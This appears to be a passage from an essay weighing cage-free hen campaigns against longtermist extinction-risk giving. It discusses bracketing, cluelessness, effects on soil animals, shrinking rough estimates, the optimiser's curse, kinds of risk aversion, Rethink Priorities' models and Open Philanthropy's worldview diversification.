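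The theory has two versions. In bottom-up bracketing, we consider the beneficiaries one at a time, drop anyone for whom we can't say which option is better, and add up the effects on the rest. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups for which we can say which option is better in total. We rank one option above another only if the second isn't better for any of those groups.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over longtermist work, since we are usually more clueless about the far future. Their example is malaria nets, but the same reasoning applies to a cage-free campaign, at least if hens are the only animals it affects. We can say the hens are better off than if the donor had done nothing, and we ignore any effects the campaign may have in the year 3000.

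Bracketing may not tell a donor whether to help hens or children. Kollin and colleagues assume for simplicity that we know how much each outcome is worth, but a donor who can't settle on a hen's moral weight doesn't know this. Nets are better if the weight is 1/500, and the campaign is better if it is 1/3. If both weights are reasonable, the effects on children and hens together don't favour either option. The effects on hens alone favour the campaign and the effects on children alone favour the nets, so top-down bracketing gives no ranking.

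Preventing extinction also benefits people alive now, so a donor who sets aside the far future still has some reason to fund it. At Adelstein's price, that benefit is worth only about 0.01 DALYs per dollar. At the lowest price in Linch's range, $100 million for a reduction in risk of 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth about 1, slightly more than the campaign's 0.8. To rule such work out, a donor must also be unsure whether it lowers the risk of extinction this century.

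One of several objections to bracketing itself is that the bottom-up version can favour an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to the first of three people and 10 to either the second or the third, depending on an event whose probability we don't know. Option B gives the first person nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the other two would have missed out under A. B always does more good in total, by 20 units to 11. But we can't say which option is better for the second person, or for the third, so bottom-up bracketing leaves both of them out and favours A, which is better for the first person.

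Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, defends the bottom-up choice on the grounds that only the first person has a definite complaint, and that complaint is against B. This argument is attractive if morality is about what each person could object to, but much less so to a donor who wants to do the most good, since that donor knows in advance that A does less.

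Both versions can also rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison may drop different people. Someone who followed such a ranking could make a series of trades and end up with a worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out plans that are clearly worse than another workable plan, then bracketing. They suspect that their solution may fail when a donor can gather information that changes which effects to drop. This is a serious gap, because a donor who feels clueless may well want to pay for research.

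Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four writers, had raised a further worry elsewhere, that the choice depends on how we divide up the effects. We could say that nets definitely save lives and that we are clueless about everything else, which favors funding them. But we could just as well say that nets slightly lower the chance of one particular future full of happy people, by possibly raising extinction risk, and that we are clueless about everything else, which favors not funding them.

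*Impartial Partially* answers that the units should be individual people, so that we can't choose units to suit the conclusion. But our choices also affect who will be born, and it's hard to compare two options for someone who exists under only one of them. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead. Regions are easier to keep track of, but it is odd to base a moral theory on them, because they can't be better or worse off.

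### Longtermist work that backfires

Longtermists can reply that some parts of the far future are easier to predict than others. If humanity dies out, it stays extinct, so a donor who prevents extinction knows roughly what the alternative was. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that imprecise probabilities would defeat their case. They don't think any reasonable set of probability assignments would include one on which efforts to reduce the risk from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation.

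Kollin and colleagues think this is far too confident. We may know that extinction would be terrible without knowing whether a particular grant makes it less likely. They borrow examples from the philosopher Friederich. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, research on new pathogens could help people who want to build weapons, and publicity about catastrophic risks could give malicious people ideas. They add that nobody can assign a sensible probability to effects that nobody has thought of.

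A donor is clueless about a grant only when it is unclear whether the likely harm outweighs the likely good. The possibility of backfiring isn't enough, since almost anything can backfire. The team that looks for viruses in sewage doesn't need to create any. An attacker might learn from its publications how to avoid detection, but that danger seems smaller than the one the team addresses. An AI grant that makes systems both safer and more useful to their developers is harder to judge. Unforeseen effects are a problem for both grants, and for campaigns about hens.

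### Ants under the feed crops

Effects that cannot be predicted can occur soon as well as in the distant future, so animal welfare giving may be less safe than it seems to a donor who distrusts long-run predictions.

Hens in barns need more feed than hens in cages, and farmers need land to grow it. When they turn a forest or a pasture into a field, they change how many small animals live there and how well those animals fare. According to *Soil invertebrates*, a topic page that Vasco Grilo last edited in April 2026, soil ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes (microscopic worms) each far outnumber all farmed animals and wild vertebrates combined.

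In *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful*, Grilo (2025) estimates that cage-free reforms change the welfare of wild arthropods, such as insects and mites, 3.39 times as much as they improve the welfare of hens. For reforms that help chickens raised for meat, the multiple is 46.2. He doesn't know whether the change is for better or worse, and he says the true effect could be anything from negligible to much larger.

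The direction of the effect depends on whether the new field holds more of these animals than the land it replaced and whether their lives are good or bad, and nobody knows either well. Having fewer ants is good if ants mostly suffer, bad if their lives are mostly good, and neither if they feel nothing.

If we apply Grilo's multiple to the campaign's 0.8 DALYs per dollar, arthropods gain or lose about 2.7 DALYs per dollar, so the campaign does either 3.5 DALYs of good per dollar or 1.9 of harm. A donor who uses exact probabilities should still fund it unless the chance of harm to arthropods is above about 65%. If the effect on arthropods were 100 times the effect on hens, that threshold would fall to 50.5%. Under the maximality rule, a donor whose range of reasonable probabilities extends above the threshold can't say the campaign is better than doing nothing.

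Bracketing might justify the campaign by setting aside the effects on arthropods and counting those on hens. This works if we are equally unsure about the effects on every group of ants. But suppose we are confident that the campaign would harm the ants in one meadow by causing it to be ploughed, and are unsure only about the total effect. The harm to those ants is then a reason to do nothing, while the benefit to the hens is a reason to run the campaign. If we can't tell whether the combined effect on the hens and those ants is good or bad, we can't use top-down bracketing to decide.

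Some advocates look for projects with fewer side effects. Mal Graham, the strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, which studies how to help wild animals, proposes "ecologically inert" projects, such as stunning wild-caught fish before slaughter or replacing rat poison on islands with bait that makes rats infertile. In *Controlling the fertility of rodents may impact soil ants and termites*, Grilo (2026) objects that the two baits use different amounts of cropland, so the swap could affect soil animals more than it affects rats.

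If even rat bait fails the test, hardly any project could pass it. An AI safety group also affects soil animals, because its staff eat food grown in fields full of ants. The soil-animal problem therefore isn't a special reason to prefer longtermist giving, although the likely gain from preventing extinction may be so large that the group's effects on soil animals don't matter.

### Soil animals and the year 2500

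In May 2026 Grilo asked whether the model behind Rethink Priorities' new cross-cause fund should count soil animals. Laura Duffy, answering for the organisation, said it was leaving out indirect effects for now and was "deeply uncertain about the magnitude or direction" of the effect on soil animals. She thought it would be irresponsible to guess at such effects without a framework for treating them equally across all projects.

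Grilo pointed out that the same model counts effects more than 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. It also already compares people with chickens, shrimp and other invertebrates, so it should be able to include ants and termites. Nick Laing, another commenter, agreed that the two cases were alike, but said we are so clueless about both that he wouldn't model either.

Duffy saw two differences. Researchers who study catastrophic risk and rank causes have already built frameworks that her team could use to estimate the long-run value of preventing extinction. And people in the field at least agree that the end of civilisation would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad.

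She acknowledged that the model assumes a time of perils, although the risk might instead stay flat or rise and fall repeatedly. Her team chose this assumption partly because it makes the calculation manageable and partly because many people who work on these risks believe it. She also suggested that a later version could discount distant effects more heavily as uncertainty grows. Donors who distrust distant effects can already give them zero weight, as in some of the fund's own worldviews.

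A small team can reasonably start with a problem because a framework for it exists, but the framework doesn't make predictions about the year 2500 more reliable. Grilo replied that strong evidence shows that housing affects how much feed chickens need, and that this changes land use. He thought the team could represent the remaining unknowns with very wide ranges, as it does for the far future.

Duffy's point about direction is stronger. An effect that is equally likely to be good or bad, and equally large either way, adds nothing to expected value, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. Leaving out an effect that is probably good can change it. Grantmakers also choose extinction projects because they expect them to lower the risk, which is at least weak evidence that they do. They don't choose cage-free campaigns for their effects on ants, so their choice isn't evidence that those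 effects are good.

But agreeing that extinction is bad doesn't settle whether a given grant prevents it, as the examples of backfiring show. That agreement is also less secure once animals count, because the people who survive may keep farming them. Only a donor who goes purely by expected value can ignore a symmetrical effect. It can still matter a great deal to a donor who is especially averse to causing harm, and the fund's model includes such attitudes.

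So the asymmetry is defensible as a provisional choice about expected value, but not as a general rule about which uncertain effects to include in the model. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities later said that he wanted to include side effects eventually, but without letting deeply uncertain ones dominate every result. Grilo asked what would happen if they really should dominate. A model that excludes effects because they would dominate can't show whether a donor ought to be clueless. Running the model once with both soil animals and the far future, and once with neither, would at least show how much each ranking depends on them.

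## Weighing a well-measured estimate against a speculative one

Donors who don't think they are clueless still have to compare estimates of very different quality. Researchers have counted the hens, pledges and hours of pain used in the estimates for cage-free campaigns. At Adelstein's price, the estimate for extinction work ranges from 0.05 to 8,000 DALYs per dollar, depending on guesses about the time of perils.

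Many donors prefer the firmer estimate. They may think that a very high figure built from guesses is probably too high, and that they should lower it before comparing it with anything else. Or they may accept the figure as the best available and still not want to bet on it. A donor who simply maximises expected value has to correct the figure for likely error but has no reason to avoid the bet.

### Marking down a rough estimate

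Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, made the best-known case for correcting such estimates in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Suppose a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an old one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would expect a better meal at the old one, despite its lower score. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, deals with this by in effect giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66:

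adjusted score = (number of reviews × average review + 10 × 3.66) ÷ (number of reviews + 10)

This formula would give the new restaurant 3.97 and the old one 4.70.

The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what we believe about an option before we see any evidence about that option in particular. Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky uses the likely size of the error instead. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve, then

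adjusted estimate = (estimate × prior variance + prior mean × error variance) ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely values spread around their average. Dario Amodei worked out the formula for adjusting an estimate toward a prior at GiveWell's request. If the prior has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 5 when its error has an SD of 1, and to about 0.1 when its error has an SD of 10.

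Karnofsky aimed this at people who say that any imaginable chance of preventing extinction must beat every other charity. Their reasoning resembles a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people by magic unless you hand over five dollars. However unlikely the threat, a large enough number seems to make paying worthwhile. But suppose the stranger's claim is worth X and its error is equally large. With the same prior, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), so more extravagant threats should count for less. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

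This works so well because a bell curve gives extreme values almost no probability. With an SD of 1, a true value of 10 is about 10^22 times less likely than a true value of 0, so practically no evidence could persuade a donor that such an option exists. Nobody knows enough about charity to be that sure. Karnofsky noted that the same method works on the logarithms of the values, which more realistically allows for charities that differ by factors of ten or a thousand. However, the method then no longer reduces extravagant claims to almost nothing.

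Karnofsky also acknowledged that choosing a prior is hard. An estimate for a deworming charity could start from the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and we don't have any of those averages. He believed that BeerAdvocate had once used more than ten imaginary reviews, and that when it cut the number, little-known beers overtook the famous ones. He concluded that donors can rarely make the adjustment by formula and have to rely partly on judgment. In a follow-up, GiveWell suggested requiring a minimum estimated impact and then favouring the options with the most robust evidence. A donor who set the minimum at the level of bednets would probably choose the hens.

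A donor can also correct for the same doubt twice. Adelstein had already lowered his estimate of the number of future people to be cautious, and Rethink Priorities had already discounted The Humane League's figure. Shrinking those numbers as if they were unadjusted would make them too low.

### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the highest of several estimates makes overestimation more likely, even when each estimate is unbiased. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician, traces the name of this effect to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. *Optimizer's curse*, a topic page, repeats their simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimate by that much.

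The curse is milder when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) still found less disappointment in such cases after correcting an error in their paper's simulations.

The curse can be severe when estimates may be wrong by powers of ten. If three projects are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one power of ten, the one with the highest estimate typically looks about seven times better than it is. With a standard deviation of three powers, it looks about 350 times better. A long list that mixes firm and speculative estimates will therefore tend to have a speculative one at the top, even if all the projects are equally good.

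Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, like Karnofsky's. It uses the spread of the whole group of estimates to decide how far to pull each one back towards the average. This works much better for 20 similar health programmes than for a cage-free campaign and a pandemic laboratory, which don't belong to any group with known results. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises effective altruists for treating Bayesian adjustment as the cure, because it replaces one hard problem with another that may be harder, finding the right prior. That is a fair complaint about the formula, but a donor who makes no adjustment is also using a prior, one under which a charity is as likely to be a million times better than average as twice as good.

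### A case in powers of ten

Suppose that an ordinary charity rates 1×. One estimate puts an animal charity at 100×, and another puts a project for the long-term future at 10,000×, or 2 and 4 in powers of ten. On that scale, the error in the animal estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 10 of the truth. The error in the long-term estimate has a standard deviation of 3, so that estimate has the same chance of being within a factor of 1,000. The prior is centred on 1×, or 0 on the same scale.

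If the prior has an SD of 1, the adjustment goes like this:

- Animals: the estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or a half, so 2 shrinks to 1. That is 10×.
- The future: the estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or a tenth, so 4 shrinks to 0.4. That is about 2.5×.

These figures are medians. The mean, which is what matters for expected value, is higher, because being wrong by a factor of ten in the good direction adds much more than being wrong by a factor of ten in the bad direction takes away. If V is the variance that remains after the adjustment,

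mean = 10^(adjusted estimate + 1.15 × V)

Here V is 0.5 for animals and 0.9 for the future. The table also gives the results for a prior with an SD of 2.

| Prior SD | Animals, median | Future, median | Animals, mean | Future, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 2.5× | 38× | 27× |
| 2 | 40× | 17× | 330× | 26,000× |

The animal charity leads slightly under the narrower prior, but the long-term future project leads by a factor of about 80 under the wider one. The estimates are the same in both cases, and the order switches at a prior standard deviation of about 1.12.

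The prior therefore determines the ranking. Under the narrower prior, one option in 32,000 is at least 10,000 times as good as the typical one, and under the wider prior, one in 44 is. A donor couldn't learn which prior is right from more research on hens or pandemics. The donor would need to know how much charitable projects differ in general, which is what Tomasik and his critics were arguing about.

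Animals have the higher median under both priors. The future leads in the second row only because of a small chance of an enormous success. The wider prior used in that row gives a project nobody has studied a mean of 40,000×, so hearing that a project rates 10,000× should slightly *lower* a donor's expectations of it. A donor who believed this would do better to fund an unstudied project at random than either of the two in the example. Hardly anyone would do that, which suggests that the wider prior makes enormous successes too likely, though it doesn't show that the narrower prior is right.

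The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. In *On priors*, Michael Dickens describes calculating results with both a log-normal prior, the kind in this example, and a Pareto prior, whose probabilities fall more slowly at the extremes. Neither shape allows for projects that do harm. He didn't build his prior from a large published set of estimates for health programmes, partly because he thought those estimates were too rough.

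The animal charity's small error is also open to question. An error SD of 1 may be reasonable for a campaign's measured effects on hens, but not necessarily for its total effects, which include everything it changes after those hens are dead. If the error SD for the total effects is 3, the same as for the long-term project, the animal charity's mean under the narrower prior falls from 38× to 17×, and the long-term project has the higher mean.

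### Three kinds of risk aversion

A donor who has corrected both estimates may still dislike gambling. In 2023 a team at Rethink Priorities published the CURVE series, which asked whether donors should maximise expected value and whether doing so would really put existential risk above everything else. The team's overview, Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, by Bob Fischer and Hayley Clatterbuck, distinguishes three attitudes:

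- Aversion to the worst outcomes gives extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out. It favours preventing extinction, and also helping huge numbers of animals that may be suffering, such as shrimp.
- Aversion to making no difference counts against spending that achieves nothing or does harm. It favours people alive now, then hens, over shrimp and extinction work.
- Aversion to unknown probabilities, or ambiguity aversion, counts against bets whose odds are mostly guesswork. It favours well-studied work such as bednets and cage-free campaigns.

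Once a donor has shrunk a shaky estimate to allow for the chance that it is too high, marking the project down again for ambiguity aversion makes sense only if the donor dislikes uncertain odds in themselves. Otherwise the donor is counting the same worry twice.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a formal theory of aversion to the worst outcomes. In her example, a day at the beach is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The expected value is 4. We can also describe the day as a certain 2, an 80% chance of 1 more and a 40% chance of another 3. A cautious person might square those chances, which gives

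2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) applies the theory to three kinds of programme. "Existential insurance" makes a disaster less likely, a steady programme does a little good in ordinary circumstances, and an "existential lottery" makes a triumph more likely, as settling Mars might. Suppose a disaster worth −100 and a triumph worth 100 each have a 5% chance, and the world is otherwise worth 0. Each programme adds 1 unit of expected value. In the last column, the insurance and the lottery might change the odds by anything from 0 to 2 percentage points, and the donor gives the most pessimistic figure three quarters of the weight.

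| Programme | Gain in expected value | Gain if the donor squares the chances | Gain if the donor dislikes unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance: disaster 1 point less likely | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Steady programme | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Lottery: triumph 1 point more likely | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Fear of the worst outcome nearly doubles the value of the insurance, while dislike of unknown odds halves it. A donor who has both attitudes could favor either option.

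Treating a pandemic grant as insurance assumes that extinction is the worst thing that could happen. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, points out that a billion years of misery would be far worse. In his model, a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one has a probability of one in ten million. Preventing extinction makes both slightly more likely, and someone who maximises expected value should strongly favour it because the happy future is 100 times as likely. But suppose a cautious donor raises each chance of doing better to the power of 1.5, which is milder than squaring it. The happy future then gets a weight of about one in 32 million and the miserable one about one in seven million, so preventing extinction looks harmful to that donor.

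Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject one of the assumptions, and he doesn't say which conclusion we should draw. He thinks including animals wouldn't solve the problem, and could make it worse if people keep treating livestock as they do now. He also argues that donors should take account of how cautious the people affected are likely to be, which would extend the conclusion to donors who don't mind risk themselves. Mogensen (2022) raises objections to that step in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*.

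Aversion to making no difference has a more predictable effect, because someone who mainly wants to be sure of having made a difference shouldn't work on preventing extinction. Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that humanity will either go extinct early or it won't, and that the chance of one person's contribution tipping the balance is "minuscule".

### Duffy's table

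In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (October 2023), Laura Duffy applied these attitudes to actual and hypothetical projects. She modelled two projects to reduce existential risk, one riskier than the other. The riskier one has a greater expected effect but is more likely to achieve nothing or to backfire. She scored each project twice, once assuming its effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years and once assuming they last 100 to 1,000 years.

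The table shows a selection of her results, scored in powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and a score of −3 means a loss of more than 1,000 units. The units change with the attitude to risk, so it is best to compare scores within a column.

| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference | Averse to unknown probabilities | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and unknown probabilities |
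|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier existential risk project, long effect | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer existential risk project, long effect | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Riskier existential risk project, short effect | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Safer existential risk project, short effect | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
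| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cage-free campaigns never score below 2, and Duffy calls them robust under nearly all reasonable kinds and levels of risk aversion. In her full results, they did harm on balance only under the most extreme setting of one model. But the safer existential risk project with long effects scores at least as high in every column but one. The risk-based case for choosing hens over that project therefore depends almost entirely on caring whether one's own money makes a difference.

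That column is also the least favourable to existential risk work because it assigns no value to lowering the probability of a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened anyway. It uses a moderate level of aversion, at which a donor would save ten people for certain unless the alternative offered at least a 5% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value would need only 1%. Duffy based this level on her own intuition and a Twitter poll. Even with a 3% threshold, none of the existential risk projects would be worth funding.

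The scores for animals depend on the moral weights. Duffy used an average welfare range of 0.29 for hens if they are sentient, and put the chance that they are at about 90%. With a welfare range of only 0.01 to 0.04, she expected that the campaigns would still beat bednets, but by less than a factor of ten. She also assumed that campaigns had become 20% to 60% less cost-effective since 2019, a smaller reduction than the 70% Rethink Priorities applied in 2026. The more recent figure of 800 DALYs per $1,000 would score 2 in the first column, not 3. The shrimp project is hypothetical, and Duffy didn't know what it would cost or whether it could succeed.

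### The 2023 cross-cause model

CURVE also produced a calculator, the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which Rethink Priorities has since replaced with a new one for its 2026 fund. Users of the 2023 model gave a range of values for each input, such as the cost of a campaign or the chance that a project backfires. Rethink Priorities combined these ranges using the Monte Carlo method. The computer drew a random value for each input, randomly determined whether the project succeeded, and recorded the result in DALYs. It repeated this 150,000 times, and the average result was an estimate of the expected value.

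The model gave the best animal projects a much higher expected value than the best health projects. For existential risk, when users allowed for a long future, the average of 150,000 draws switched between positive and negative from one run to the next. It stabilized only after billions of draws.

Suppose a project has a one-in-ten-million chance of gaining a billion DALYs and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 100 DALYs. But about 98.5% of simulation runs with 150,000 draws would contain no success and give a value of zero, while a run with one success would give about 6,700. If the project might also cause a disaster of the same size, some runs would give about −6,700.

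With a long future, existential risk projects came out far ahead in expected value, but almost all of their lead came from extreme values of a few very uncertain inputs, especially how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads through space. Extreme values mattered for ordinary projects too, so the result could depend on where a user happened to set the upper limit of a range. The model also drew every input independently, but Rethink Priorities pointed out that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where people settle space quickly, reducing existential risk could be hugely harmful.

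By default, the model covered only the next 1,000 years. One commenter thought this was far too short for anyone who takes longtermism seriously, and several times too long for a case based only on the next few generations. The developers agreed that it was a compromise.

The cutoff favours animals if the future is likely to be long and safe. With a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year, it removes only about a third of the value of work to prevent extinction. But if a short time of perils is followed by almost no risk, the value of that work at Adelstein's price falls from 8,000 DALYs per dollar to about 0.08. The cage-free campaign stays at 0.8, about ten times as much.

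Another commenter thought the model undervalued longtermist work by a factor of more than 10^20, because surviving the time of perils could be worth 10^70 happy lives. Someone replied that, at today's population, this would require a later extinction risk of about 10^-60 per century. They added that people tend to give futures of 10^50 and 10^70 lives similar probabilities because they can't intuitively grasp either number. On some Pareto distributions, exceeding 10^70 is 10^20 times less likely than exceeding 10^50, which exactly cancels the extra value, so the result again depends on the choice of prior.

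Like Tomasik, the commenter who proposed 10^70 thought the real gap is much smaller because helping people or animals now also has long-run effects. The model left those effects out, so the comparison was unfair with either a short or a long cutoff.

Rethink Priorities also studied how quickly forecasts lose value, using the results of development economics trials over periods of 1 to 20 years. Uncertainty grew gradually with time, so a Bayesian would shrink longer-term estimates more. That supports shrinking estimates of distant benefits, but we can't determine from 20 years of data how much to shrink an estimate of a benefit in the year 3000.

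### What risk aversion costs an impartial donor

Aversion to making no difference does the most to favour hens over extinction work, and it is also the hardest attitude to defend for someone who only wants the world to be better. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, show this with a coin toss. If you do nothing, the world will be worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. You can choose between two actions:

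| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 21 |

Option A always makes a difference of 10. Option B makes no difference on heads and a difference of 21 on tails, so a donor who is averse enough to making no difference will choose A. But the world has an even chance of being worth 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 21 under B, so anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should choose B.

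Groups of cautious donors can do worse still. Suppose two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, and a long shot, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two long shots will succeed. If both donors choose the long shot, they save four lives, as many as if both had played safe, and cause no harm. The same could happen across a movement if each donor avoided work to prevent extinction because their own grant would probably achieve nothing.

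Greaves and colleagues don't claim that wanting to make a difference is wrong. A donor may reasonably want their life to have visibly helped someone. But that reason concerns the donor, and neither the hens nor future people gain anything from it. The objection also doesn't apply to aversion to the worst outcomes, which concerns the state of the world and not who improved it.

*Better difference-making views*, a reply, tries to repair the attitude. It proposes ranking each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and comparing them in that order, so it no longer matters which outcome goes with heads and which with tails. It also proposes that inaction should not be the only baseline. These changes may remove the conflict with the good of the world, but the reply suggests that they could favour long shots, including longtermist ones, even more than plain expected value does. A donor who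 hoped to justify hen campaigns this way might end up with a stronger case for work to prevent extinction.

After CURVE, the leaders of Rethink Priorities decided not to rely on expected value alone. They found no decisive argument for any one theory of how to choose under risk, so they planned to apply several and look for options that do well under most of them. They named chicken campaigns as a good example. In the columns of Duffy's table given here, though, the campaigns tie for first place only once, for donors who are averse to making no difference. An option can do well under every theory without being the best under any, so a donor still has to decide how much each theory should count.

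## Splitting a budget between conflicting moral views

Many donors respond to this disagreement by funding both causes. Some do this because each cause has a limited number of excellent projects, and others because they find two moral views partly convincing and don't want to ignore either. The best-known version is worldview diversification, the policy of Open Philanthropy and its successor, Coefficient Giving. A worldview is a set of moral and factual assumptions that supports a certain kind of giving. For example, someone who gives hens a high moral weight and distrusts long-range forecasts will favour cage-free campaigns, while someone who thinks most people have yet to be born may favour pandemic research.

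### Open Philanthropy's buckets

Karnofsky (2016), in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, begins with the case against splitting. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, but nothing comparable happens to a funder whose grants achieve nothing, so a funder has less reason to spread its bets. The gaps between causes also looked enormous. Open Philanthropy then estimated that a dollar spared more than 200 hens from cages. If a hen's year mattered as much as a person's, campaigns did about 10,000 times as much good as bednets, and if hens didn't matter, campaigns did none. Karnofsky thought it unlikely that the true moral weight fell in the narrow range where the two would be close. (That range looks less narrow now that the estimate is 10 hens per dollar.)

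He still favoured splitting, partly because of diminishing returns. He guessed that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much to a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares of money and ten worldviews, and a single share does 5 units of good if given to the best worldview and 1 if given to any other.

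- All ten shares in the best worldview: 2 × 5 = 10 units.
- One share in each: 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 units.

If the best worldview were nine times as good as the others, the two plans would tie at 18 units. So diminishing returns don't justify an even split between causes when one looks thousands of times better. Karnofsky accepts this, and says the argument holds only for worldviews with fairly similar expected value. He had the impression that the plausible ones were "in the same ballpark", though he found this hard to model. Even if one cause were only ten times as good as the other, a funder should give it about 96% of the budget, assuming that ten times the money does twice the good at every scale.

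Karnofsky's other main argument, which doesn't need a common scale, starts with people who have incompatible values and don't yet know which of them will be rich. He thinks they would agree that whoever becomes rich should fund everyone's favourite causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On his numbers, the rich person would give up at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others would gain far more. He also saw practical benefits, such as having experienced staff in several fields if the funder later changes its mind.

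In 2018 Open Philanthropy described how it planned to divide the money into separate budgets, which it called buckets. It was choosing mainly between three worldviews:

- a long-termist one, which judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects;
- a near-termist one that includes animals;
- a near-termist one that counts only people.

Each bucket would have its own measure of success and its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. Karnofsky, who also wrote this post, expected the long-termist buckets to get at least half of the total. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", in practice GiveWell's recommendations. Farm animals would get a substantial share, but he left open how much it would grow. He favoured the long term partly because the people he considered most thoughtful about effective altruism disproportionately did so.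 This is fairly weak evidence, since they had joined the same movement and heard the same arguments.

He didn't give long-termists who care about animals a separate bucket, because he thought the same grants would serve them and the long-termists who don't. That assumption is questionable if preventing extinction also preserves factory farms or spreads wild animals to other planets.

According to the post, the two-envelopes problem was one reason Open Philanthropy didn't put every grant on one scale. Averaging over possible moral weights would send nearly all the near-term money to animals if the weights are measured relative to a person, but to people if they are measured relative to a chicken.

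A single scale would also rule out some extraordinary opportunities. Suppose a dollar spent on cage-free work improves 1,000 chicken-years, while ordinary health charities need $500 to improve one human year. If a chicken counts for 0.5% of a person, the cage-free work does 2,500 times as much good per dollar. Suppose also that a treatment for a rare disease would improve two million human years for $1 million. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant but less than half as good as the cage-free work, so a funder using a single scale would turn it down. Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding it. An animal advocate could answer that the same $1 million would have improved a billion chicken-years, and that this sounds less impressive only because we are used to ignoring chickens.

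He called a half-and-half split "a blunt and unprincipled approach to uncertainty", though he thought it solved many of these problems. He hoped to improve on it by asking what deals people with different worldviews would make. For example, they might agree to give more money to whichever worldview had the most outstanding opportunities at the time.

### What Coefficient Giving does now

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an "animal-inclusive" one. The organisation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, but says it has no precise formula. It argues that some worldviews may share no unit of value, because they disagree about what kinds of things matter as well as how much. It admits that this position is philosophically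 controversial, and that its grants won't be the best possible by any single standard.

This is hard to reconcile with Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which says the organisation has historically tried to make the last dollar do equal good within cause areas and "sometimes across" them. Making returns equal across two causes requires measuring both in the same unit. The two statements are consistent only if the organisation compares causes within one worldview, such as biosecurity and AI, and uses some other method to divide money between hens and extinction risk.

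Outside donors now have more influence on the split. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that its programmes are now funds that donors can support separately. In a forum post about the change, Coefficient Giving said it was comfortable if these donors' choices moved the overall split away from what it would consider ideal.

### One budget and five answers

Suppose a donor has 60% credence (degree of belief) in a view on which a dollar for animals does 10 units of good and a dollar for the future does 1. The other 40% is in a view on which a dollar for animals does 1 unit and a dollar for the future does 1,000,000.

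One way to combine them is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view recommends it, and the donor averages the scores, weighted by credence:

animals = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4

future = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 400,000.6

The future gets everything, although the donor thinks the view that favours animals is more likely to be right.

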